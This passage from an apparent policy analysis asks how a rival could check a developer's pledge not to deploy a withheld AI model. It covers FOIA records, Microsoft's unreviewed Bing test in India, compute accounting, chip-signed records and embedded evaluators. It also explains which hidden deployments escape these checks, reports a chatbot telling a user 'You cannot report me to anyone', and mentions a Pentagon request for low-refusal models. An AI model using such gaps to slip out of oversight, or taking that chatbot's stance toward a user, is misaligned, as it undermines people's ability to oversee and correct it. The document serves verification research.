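Classified contracts do not appear on the site. The Defense Department's ordinary contract records appear after a 90-day delay, half the length of A and B's pledge. When an agency buys through a cloud company or a reseller, the site names that company as the recipient, so a search for B would not find a purchase of B's model from Amazon. Main contractors have to report many of their subcontracts, but paying for access to a model as part of a cloud bill may not count as a subcontract.

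The data can also be wrong. Poulson reports that false $1 subcontracts got into federal procurement data. A man named Lovelace, who reported the problem to an inspector general, told Poulson that the entries could as easily have been for any amount. A rival who found B's name in a single line of spending data would be wise to look for other evidence.

### What a freedom of information lawsuit produced

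The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor, request records from a US federal agency. The Intercept sued under FOIA, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It reported the results in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

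These pages were much more informative than spending data. All four companies agreed to give the department access to their best language models, brief it on how the models performed, and share projections of where the technology was going. A company that has promised its best models to the Pentagon will find it harder to withhold one, and a rival such as A could take this into account before hearing of any particular deployment.

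A February 27, 2026 amendment extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, possibly including the regional commands. The government blacked out the entire section called "System Oversight". It also removed the descriptions of products and services added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. As of September, The Intercept was still waiting for the Pentagon to release the other three companies' documents on classified networks.

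One of the released documents may not have been genuine in the sense that mattered. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a version of OpenAI's contract that referred to "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". These are close to what a rival would be looking for, a special version of a model that the public cannot get.

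A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the right one would follow at some point. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the language, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

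OpenAI's account may well be true, but when The Intercept published in September, neither side had given it the final text. The request was for signed contracts only, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. The later amendment for classified networks has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the text beneath it is blacked out. It is reasonable to conclude that the Pentagon wanted such models and that the two sides discussed them, but whether OpenAI delivered any is still unknown.

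### What freedom of information law leaves out

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires an agency to keep secret, and such laws cover both the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal advice, among other things.

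An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. If A asked an intelligence agency whether it was using B's model, A would likely get this reply. The agency should give the same reply whether or not it has the model, so A would learn nothing from it.

FOIA covers federal agencies, not commercial customers, so nobody can use it to get a bank's contract with B, although a regulator may hold records about the bank. State public records laws sometimes cover police forces and public universities. Britain's freedom of information law does not cover its intelligence agencies.

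Delay is another obstacle, because agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days but commonly take months or years on large requests. The Intercept published OpenAI's February 27 amendment on September 8, more than six months after the parties signed it. If B had begun supplying an agency on the first day of the pledge and A had obtained the papers at that speed, A would have received them 12 days after the pledge ended. B might also learn of the request before the papers are released, because agencies generally notify a company before they release what may be its confidential information, and the company can object.

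### Microsoft's test in India

A former employee was the source of the best-known report that a company had deployed an unreleased model without the required approval. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board and agreed on capability levels at which it would review a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft says that GPT-4 was one of the models that went through this process.

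In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in an account in the NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained a version of the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval.

Kokotajlo's complaint was secondhand, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was his only specific complaint and predicted that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. Microsoft then reversed its denial, as Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, noted in a letter asking Sam Altman about OpenAI's safety practices.

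Stronger evidence came in 2026 from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told a federal court in California that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but worried about the precedent because the companies would need reliable procedures once models became more powerful.

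OpenAI's own directors also found out late. TheZvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker profile of Altman in which an employee asks a board member, Tasha McCauley, as she leaves a meeting, whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. The profile calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, so the accounts differ somewhat on what Microsoft was running. They agree that Microsoft skipped a required review, and this now seems well established, given a witness in court and Microsoft's change of position.

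The chatbot's users in India were ordinary people rather than selected customers, and some complained about it online. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing it publicly in November 2022, with problems much like those that made news after the worldwide launch in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that when an Indian user named Gupta raised the possibility of reporting the chatbot, it answered, "You cannot report me to anyone."

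Gupta could have published screenshots of the conversation, which would have proved that the chatbot existed but not shown which model was producing the answers. When reporters asked in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been accurate about 2020, but it did not identify the model behind Gupta's conversation. The public first heard that the model might have been GPT-4 from Kokotajlo's account, about 19 months after the November 2022 traces.

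A restricted deployment would leave fewer such traces, since the developer can ask fifty firms to keep quiet but can't ask the same of a search engine's users. The India case also suggests that, besides complaints, A would need somebody who knew which model was running. In that case, those people worked at Microsoft and OpenAI.

### What employees may report, and to whom

Such people take a risk when they speak. Kokotajlo's group said that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law also bar an employee from sending B's customer list to A. US trade secret law protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but this protection doesn't cover revealing it to a rival company.

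California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior at the company. An employee who thought only that B had broken its pledge to A would have trouble using this protection unless B had written the pledge into its published safety framework.

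People with security clearances have fewer choices. They sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime even if it exposes wrongdoing. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, intelligence agencies' employees and contractors can lawfully bring a complaint to the intelligence committees of Congress, normally through the agency's inspector general. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, and disagreements about public policy do not qualify. A separate law protects defense contractors' employees who tell certain officials about lawbreaking or serious danger, but it does not apply to the intelligence agencies.

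A company's broken promise to a competitor would rarely be a valid complaint under either law, because the agency would have done nothing illegal by buying the model. If an inspector general took up the case, the findings would go to other people with clearances, and the competitor would not hear about them.

Secrecy can also keep B's staff from sharing information with one another. An engineer from B who works inside a military unit, as OpenAI's amendment allows, may know which version the unit runs but not be allowed to tell a manager without clearance. The manager who signs B's declarations to A might then omit a use of the model in good faith. Dario Amodei was in a comparable position when Bloomberg asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, The Intercept reported.

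### Reporters with sources inside the government

Journalists have found several government uses of AI in 2026 that the agencies had not announced, including the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, was using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The Intercept describes this as happening despite Hegseth's ban on the company, but it may not have broken the ban because military units still had time to comply.

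For A, the Mythos report would have been more useful than the one about Central Command, because it named a model that the public could not use, while Central Command's supplier was already public knowledge. Both reports depended on people willing to talk, and readers could not check them against a document. The AFRICOM document was easier to verify but contained less about the model. A rival would do best to look for cases covered by both a document and people's accounts.

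Reporters also cover what interests their readers. Dozens of them write about a war or a dispute with the Pentagon, but there may be no coverage when a bank installs a model on its own machines.

### Courts, Congress and the stock exchange

Lawsuits can reveal facts that outsiders could not get by asking. The India test came up in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, and Anthropic's case against the Defense Department put on record when the department began to use Claude Gov. Anyone can read most filings in federal cases for a small fee.

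But parties can ask a judge to seal documents, and protective orders often let only the other side's lawyers see commercial secrets. If a case involves secret programs, the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out. Lawsuits also take years. Campbell testified more than three years after the test in India.

Members of Congress can call executives to testify publicly under oath, and a committee can subpoena documents. Warren and Trahan only sent a letter, which OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. Such letters are still useful because they gather scattered reports and put a date on a company's denial. Hearings on classified programs are closed. Members of the intelligence committees might know that an agency was using B's model, but they could not tell A or the voters.

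Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about important contracts and risks. Their filings can contain information they have not disclosed elsewhere, as Anthropic's November statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission about automated AI research did. The disclosure rules are weaker for customers. Accounting rules require a company to disclose that a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. A two-year, $200 million Pentagon agreement brings in at most about $100 million a year, which would reach 10% only for a company with revenue of $1 billion or less. Companies can also redact sensitive parts of the contracts they file, and a federal rule requires them to leave out classified information.

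| Source | What it can reveal | Who can read it | What secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | Model, type of customer, sometimes names | Everyone | Whatever the developer prefers to omit |
| Contract notices and spending data | Buyer, seller, value, date | Everyone, after 90 days for most defense records | Classified contracts; developers whose models arrive through a cloud company |
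| Records released under FOIA | Contract terms, services, staff | The requester, and everyone if the requester publishes | Classified and confidential business text |
| Security authorization lists | Approved hosting and the agencies that authorized it | Everyone | Classified networks; often the model |
| Cloud documentation | Models on offer and their regions | Everyone, for the public part | Copies made for one customer; classified regions |
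| Customers' statements | The customer and its use of the model | Everyone | Anything a contract forbids the customer to mention |
| Journalists' reports | Use, sometimes the model | Everyone | Sources' names, and therefore much of the proof |
| Former employees | Model, dates, broken procedures | Regulators, or everyone if they speak publicly | Classified facts and trade secrets |
| Court filings | Sworn accounts and internal documents | Everyone, for unsealed filings | Sealed evidence and state secrets |
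| Hearings in Congress | Executives' answers under oath | Everyone, for open sessions | Anything discussed in closed session |
| Securities filings | Major contracts, risks, large customers | Everyone | Customers' names, smaller contracts, classified information |

### What silence proves

If A searches all of these and finds nothing, it can be somewhat more confident that B has kept its word. How much more depends on how likely a hidden deployment was to leave a trace. The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real chances, and the known cases are a poor guide because they leave out deployments that stayed hidden.

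Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has an undeclared deployment. Suppose also that a program with 50 firms would leave a public trace 70% of the time, and that A finds no trace. Out of 1,000 rivals in B's position, 100 would have such a program, and 30 of those would leave no trace. The other 900 would leave no trace because they have no program. So 30 of the 930 rivals without a trace have a program, and the chance that B has one falls to about 3%.

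Suppose a deployment on a classified network has only a 15% chance of leaving a trace. Then 85 of the 100 deployments stay hidden, and a fruitless search lowers the chance that there is a deployment only from 10% to 85 in 985, or about 9%, so A would have gained almost nothing by looking. In general, if *p* is the chance of a deployment before the search and *t* is the chance that a deployment leaves a trace, the chance of a deployment after a fruitless search is *p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

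| A's starting suspicion | After silence, if A suspects a 50-firm program (70% chance of a trace) | After silence, if A suspects a classified deployment (15% chance of a trace) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% | 11% | 27% |
| 50% | 23% | 46% |

A will seldom know which kind of deployment to suspect. If it splits its 10% equally between the two, hearing nothing lowers the total to about 6%, and nearly three-quarters of that is the chance of a classified deployment. The longer A hears nothing, the more its suspicion should shift from the firms to the agency.

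With 50 firms, the 70% figure requires only that each has an independent 2.4% chance of revealing the program. At the same rate, the chance of disclosure would be 22% with ten firms and 2.4% with a single bank. Silence is therefore substantial evidence against a program the size of Glasswing, but almost none against one customer having its own copy of the model.

Silence is also weaker evidence early on. If the chance of discovery is the same each month and reaches 70% over the six months, only about 18% of programs would have come to light after one month, and A's estimate would still be about 8%. It would be about 6% after three months and would fall to 3% only as the pledge was ending.

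Somebody also has to notice the trace. The Indian users' complaints were on the internet for months before reporters connected them with Bing. If A would spot only half of the traces that a 50-firm program left, its chance of detecting the program is 35%, and finding nothing lowers A's estimate to about 7% instead of 3%. A could improve its odds by paying people to read contract data, court filings and cloud catalogs, but this helps much less with classified deployments. Notices, spending data and FOIA releases all omit them for the same reason, so finding nothing in all three is hardly better evidence than finding nothing in one.

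A trace can also be false, such as a fake subcontract or a draft contract that a government lawyer mistakes for the signed one. Suppose B has a 5% chance of appearing in some misleading record even if it has supplied no one. An apparent trace of a 50-firm program would then raise A's estimate of the chance that B has deployed from 10% to about 61%. An apparent trace of a classified deployment would raise it only to 25%, so if A released its own model on that evidence, it would have a 75% chance of being wrong about B.

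## Checking a pledge when the customers are secret

A can learn very little about a single secret customer from silence, so A would want B to agree in advance to some form of checking. B could report its own deployments, let outsiders measure its chips, or let them read its files and talk to its staff. Each method is easier to apply to a program with 50 firms than to one agency. Some of these methods already exist, but no developers appear to have used them to check a no-deploy pledge.

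### What B would declare

In a declaration, a developer tells the other parties which models it supplies and to whom. If B has never mentioned the bank, it can later claim that it thought the contract fell outside the pledge, but it can't claim that after signing a statement that nobody outside the company has the model. A declaration also gives a checker a specific claim to test.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, proposes starting with confidential declarations, in which organizations with large numbers of AI chips would state which clusters they own and what they use them for. The information about use is far more sensitive because it includes model weights, code and customers' prompts. The paper therefore proposes secure hardware on which a checker could run agreed tests on this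 material without copying it. The hardware would let out little more than a "pass" or "fail".

The RAND scheme is meant for governments checking each other's largest AI projects. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, come closer to what A needs, but they write about models that developers use themselves. They want developers to report how these models relate to the public ones, their share of computing, what safeguards apply, and roughly how many employees have access. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the details under confidentiality agreements.

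A and B could use the same two levels for outside customers. The third party might be a law firm, an accounting firm or an evaluation group that both companies accept.

| Item | What A receives | What the third party reads |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | How many there are, and whether anyone outside B uses them | Every version, including government versions, with test results |
| Outside customers | The number of governments, businesses and testers | Names, contracts and start dates, including customers of cloud companies and resellers |
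| Copies of the weights | Whether any copy has left the machines of B and its cloud partners | Who holds each copy, and where |
| Amount of use | Whether the total is under an agreed ceiling | Users, tokens and chips for each customer, by month |
| Omissions | Whether B has left anything out for legal reasons | The reason, where the law allows B to give it |

The row on omissions is hard to get right, because if B reported an omission only when it had a secret customer, the entry would reveal that the customer existed. B could give the same noncommittal answer every month, as intelligence agencies do, but A would learn nothing from it. The only real remedy is a third party whose staff hold security clearances.

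Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores at every major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If B declared its customers every 90 days, it could supply the agency on the first day of a six-month pledge and not have to disclose it until the pledge was half over. Monthly declarations, with immediate notice of any new customer, would suit A better.

### Compute accounting

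B can still leave a customer out. Compute accounting is a way to look for omissions by checking that the work B declares for a set of chips adds up to what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips because electricity has many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up very little space. In outline, the procedure would be:

1. B declares its clusters and the work that each one did during the month.
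2. The checker measures how many hours the chips were running, for example with tamper-evident electricity meters on the servers.
3. The checker re-runs a random sample of the declared work on chips it trusts, to confirm that B really did that work.
4. The checker converts the declared work into chip-hours.
5. The checker subtracts this figure from the measured hours. The remainder is an estimate of how much undeclared work B could have done.
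6. Separately, the checker looks for clusters that B has not declared, by tracing chips from the factory onward and inspecting suspicious sites.

Step 4 causes the most trouble. One version of the conversion is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

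Suppose B's chips ran for 100,000 hours, and the checker assumes 40% utilization because that is usual for the kind of work B declared. If B's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the declared work took only 80,000 hours, and B could use the other 20,000 for undeclared work. If instead the checker assumes 50% and B reaches only 40%, 20,000 hours look suspicious although B has done nothing wrong.

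The paper describes two ways to reduce this error. The checker can estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips draw, or compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Both methods remain imprecise. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. An accounting error of 1% would therefore be a very good result.

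### Six chips in a fleet of 100,000

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 analysts at an intelligence agency each use a million tokens a day, and that one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second. The analysts need 500 million tokens a day, or about 5,800 a second, which six chips can supply. If B has 100,000 chips, a 1% error in accounting for them amounts to 1,000 chips. The checker would need an error below 0.006% to notice the six.

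The assumed speed is realistic. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that on one day in early 2025 about 1,800 chips produced 168 billion tokens. That is roughly 1,070 tokens a second per chip, and the chips also had to process users' prompts. Even if a larger model ran at a tenth of that speed and the analysts did all their work in eight hours, B would need only about 174 chips.

| Use of the model | Tokens a day | Chips at 1,000 tokens a second | Share of 100,000 chips |
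|---|---|---|---|
| 500 analysts at a million tokens each | 500 million | 6 | 0.006% |
| The draft ceiling of 10 billion tokens a month | 333 million | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5,000 people at 50 firms, a million tokens each | 5 billion | 58 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 people at 50 firms, a million tokens each | 100 billion | 1,157 | 1.2% |

Only the last program would exceed the 1% error, and only slightly. Compute accounting therefore couldn't enforce the ceiling in the draft clauses, because B could produce ten times the permitted output and still be far below that error.

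Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that a small deployment's power use could fall within a meter's margin of error. Compute accounting is much better suited to the other half of a slowdown, an agreement not to train new models, because training a frontier model takes too many chips to go unnoticed.

### Records signed by the chips

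A more precise method would have the chips record what they run. Some chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let only approved basic software start. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, code and data produced the result. It could also keep a count of certificates in protected storage, so that B could not delete one without detection.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small separate processor for this purpose. It would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and track all the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its records.

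The processor would issue a "receipt" for each piece of work. The devices could then combine receipts into a broader claim without revealing the details. For example, they could combine three receipts, each giving the computing that one chip contributed to a model, into one statement that the total was below an agreed limit. To show that it had not used the withheld model, B could produce receipts for all the work in its data centers, show that none of it involved the model, and show that the total matched the capacity of the chips.

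Signed records could in principle reveal the use of the six chips. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip records, or devices that copy the traffic between chips, might verify even small deployments of a frontier model. But the records for a permitted model and a forbidden one would differ only in the model. If B's own staff may use the withheld model, the same job would leave nearly identical records whether B ran it for a bank clerk or for its own engineer. The checker would therefore also need B's customer accounts and invoices.

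The technology isn't ready either. Petrie and colleagues expect a very secure version to take several years. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and they estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion. Devices that copy the traffic between servers may be easier to add to existing clusters, but a single device could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to store only samples.

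Narrower uses are closer to being put into practice. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used existing hardware protections to carry out confidential safety tests. A and B could probably use a similar arrangement to measure whether a model was over their threshold, but they would not learn who was using the model.

### Copies outside the developer's fleet

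If B delivers the weights to the bank or the agency, the model runs on machines outside B's fleet. A could have a complete and accurate record of how B's chips were used and still know nothing about either deployment. Extending that record to the customers' machines would require their consent, which an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to give.

Petrie and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their devices could encrypt a model's weights so that only particular other devices could decrypt them, and keep a log of every transfer. B could then prove that the weights had gone only to machines on a stated list. The devices could also enforce a license that expires.

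For this to work, the weights would have to stay inside such devices from the end of training, because a single copy outside them would defeat the scheme. The agency would also have to buy the same devices and accept the license, which the Pentagon would probably resist.

For now, a checker would have to rely on B's records of who copied the weights and where they went. In its current safety policy, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI systems search them for problems, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". Such logs might show that a withheld model was being used on internal projects, but they might not record the transfer of finished weights to a cloud company, which may not count as development.

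### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. These evaluators are a more promising way to check a pledge when the customers are secret than anything based on chips, because they can read contracts and ask questions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while only the developer is using the model. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all deployments. An evaluator checking the monitoring would need a list of deployments, and would probably find the 50 firms on it even if they weren't checking the pledge.

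Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an independent evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

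OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choices, which include Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. But he argued that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise, which he took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He hoped the program would lead to fuller access, though it may be too early to judge.

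None of these evaluators is assigned to look for secret customers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses the risk that a model covertly works against its developer. Its method would still suit a pledge, because evaluators would try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. B could add the claim that "nobody outside the company has used this model since January 1". The evaluators would then check customer accounts, agreements with cloud companies and records of weight transfers.

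Anthropic says it gives evaluators information that it cannot publish, and it cites details of its computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If METR's team can read the company's computing records, it could do rough compute accounting without any new hardware. The team would rely on the company's own figures, but staff who falsified them for months would run a serious risk of being caught.

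The small size of METR's team is a weakness. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. That seems right for a general safety assessment, but checking a list of customers is a smaller job, and six people might manage it if B let them talk to the sales department.

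Financial ties are another weakness. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A reader might reasonably doubt that Accenture would report a customer it had helped Anthropic win. METR looks better on this point.

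Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, describes how OpenAI fired three employees in the fall, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

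Baker and colleagues propose interviews that would reduce this fear. B would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the checker controls. Each employee would read the parts of B's declaration about their own work and say whether they were accurate. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so B could not tell who had reported something.

Relying on insiders to reveal a breach works best when many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each person who knew of a breach had an independent 2% chance of revealing it, a breach known to 287 people would almost certainly come out. If only a dozen cleared engineers supplied an agency, the chance would be about 22%, and B could choose engineers it trusted to keep quiet.

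### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord calls on each signatory to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva, so a company that already has an external evaluator need not hire an auditor. Anthropic mentions the accord when it explains its work with METR, and OpenAI says it is keeping its accord commitments through its four agreements. So far the accord has added no check beyond the ones already described.

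A conventional auditor would still be useful, because if the bank pays B for a license, there will be a contract, an invoice and a payment to check. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as a supplementary check because a company can forge documents, though forgery is harder where employees can report it. An audit would be less likely to find a free trial. It could also miss an agency that buys through a cloud company, whose payments to B might cover many customers at once.

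CNBC reported that the accord left open who would pay the outsiders, what they could see and who they would report to. As reported, it gives a rival no right to an auditor's findings. A and B would have to add that right to their own agreement, for example by having B's auditor send A a one-line confirmation each month.

### Inspectors with security clearances

A can check directly only if someone can inspect the agency's network. Some people have the right clearances, such as the Defense Contract Audit Agency's auditors, who examine classified contracts for the Pentagon. But their findings go to the government, not to a supplier's competitors.

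Baker and colleagues describe how states have handled similar problems in arms control. The host's representatives accompany inspectors everywhere, and both sides examine the equipment. An inspector on a classified network could compute a fingerprint of each model file, a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. The inspector could then compare these codes with the fingerprint of B's withheld model to check whether the agency had that exact file, and would need to tell A only "yes" or "no".

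The fingerprint would not match if B had trained the agency's version even slightly further, as a developer would normally do for a government customer. The inspector would then have to test the model's abilities on the network itself, which takes longer and reveals more to the inspector. An agency might tolerate a fingerprint check if its government strongly supported the pledge, but it would probably refuse the longer tests.

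### Governments that vouch for their suppliers

A simpler check would be for the government to state that none of its agencies was using B's model. This would take little effort and no visit, but A would have to trust the customer. A government that wanted the model enough to break the pledge could lie, or it could decline to comment on intelligence matters, as it normally does. An official might also make a false statement in good faith, not knowing that another agency had bought the model.

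Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could make such statements more reliable by checking each other with their own intelligence services. They point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. A company would have to rely on its government to spy on a foreign agency. If A is Chinese and B is American, A might believe Washington's assurance only after Beijing had tried to disprove it, and Beijing might not tell A what it had found.

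### What a foreign rival might accept

Two American companies could agree on METR or an accounting firm fairly easily, but in the table, A is Chinese and B is American. The same objections would apply in reverse when B checked A.

| Check | Why A might accept it | Why A might refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration read by a third party | It is cheap, both sides do the same, and A's own customers stay secret | Nothing in it reveals an omission, and American courts could give orders to an American third party |
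| Compute accounting | Measurements depend less on B's honesty | Meters could hide spying devices, and the method misses small deployments |
| Signed chip records | They could be precise and reveal little else | B's chips come from American designers, so A may suspect hidden flaws |
| Embedded evaluators | They can examine contracts and question staff | Most are American, some take money from B, and they may lack clearances |
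| Accord auditor | A professional firm has a reputation to lose | The accord is a voluntary arrangement between American companies and their government |
| Cleared inspectors | Only they could examine the agency's network | B's government would decide who got a clearance |
| Government assurance | A false official statement could damage relations | The government making it may be the customer |

A third-party institution would remove some of these objections. Baker and colleagues think companies and states may trust a third party more readily than a rival, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. They also suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A Swiss interviewer working for the American government might satisfy A about B's bank customer, but probably not about the CIA.

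### The check that would detect each case

The entries are for a case in which B has left the use out of its declaration and only the methods available in December 2026 can be used.

| Case | Check most likely to detect it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence agency | A cleared inspector, if the agency allows one; otherwise an employee who speaks in an interview | Compute accounting, because the model runs elsewhere; evaluators and auditors without clearances |
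| 2. Bank, own machines | An auditor who reads contracts and payments, or an evaluator who checks transfers of the weights | Compute accounting, for the same reason |
| 3. Fifty vetted firms | Embedded evaluators with access to customer accounts; interviews, because many employees would know | Compute accounting, unless tens of thousands of people use the model heavily |
| 4. Government test | An evaluator who checks when the tester's account opened and closed | Compute accounting; a test needs very few chips |
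| 5. Own staff | Embedded evaluators or interviews, because the model is part of daily work | An auditor, since no outsider pays |

Case 4 matters only if the pledge forbids testing, or if B lets a test turn into ordinary use. The tester could confirm the dates itself, and a public institute would have little reason to refuse. Case 5 would be a breach only if A had asked for a limit on internal deployment.

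Most of these checks will produce doubtful results, such as a few percent of chip-hours that nobody can explain or an employee who refuses to answer, more often than proof. Baker and colleagues recommend responding in stages, with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation before any penalty. A and B could copy this by giving B, say, ten days to explain a discrepancy to the third party before A may release its own model. Ten days is a long time in a six-month pledge, but without the delay A might end the agreement over a faulty electricity meter.
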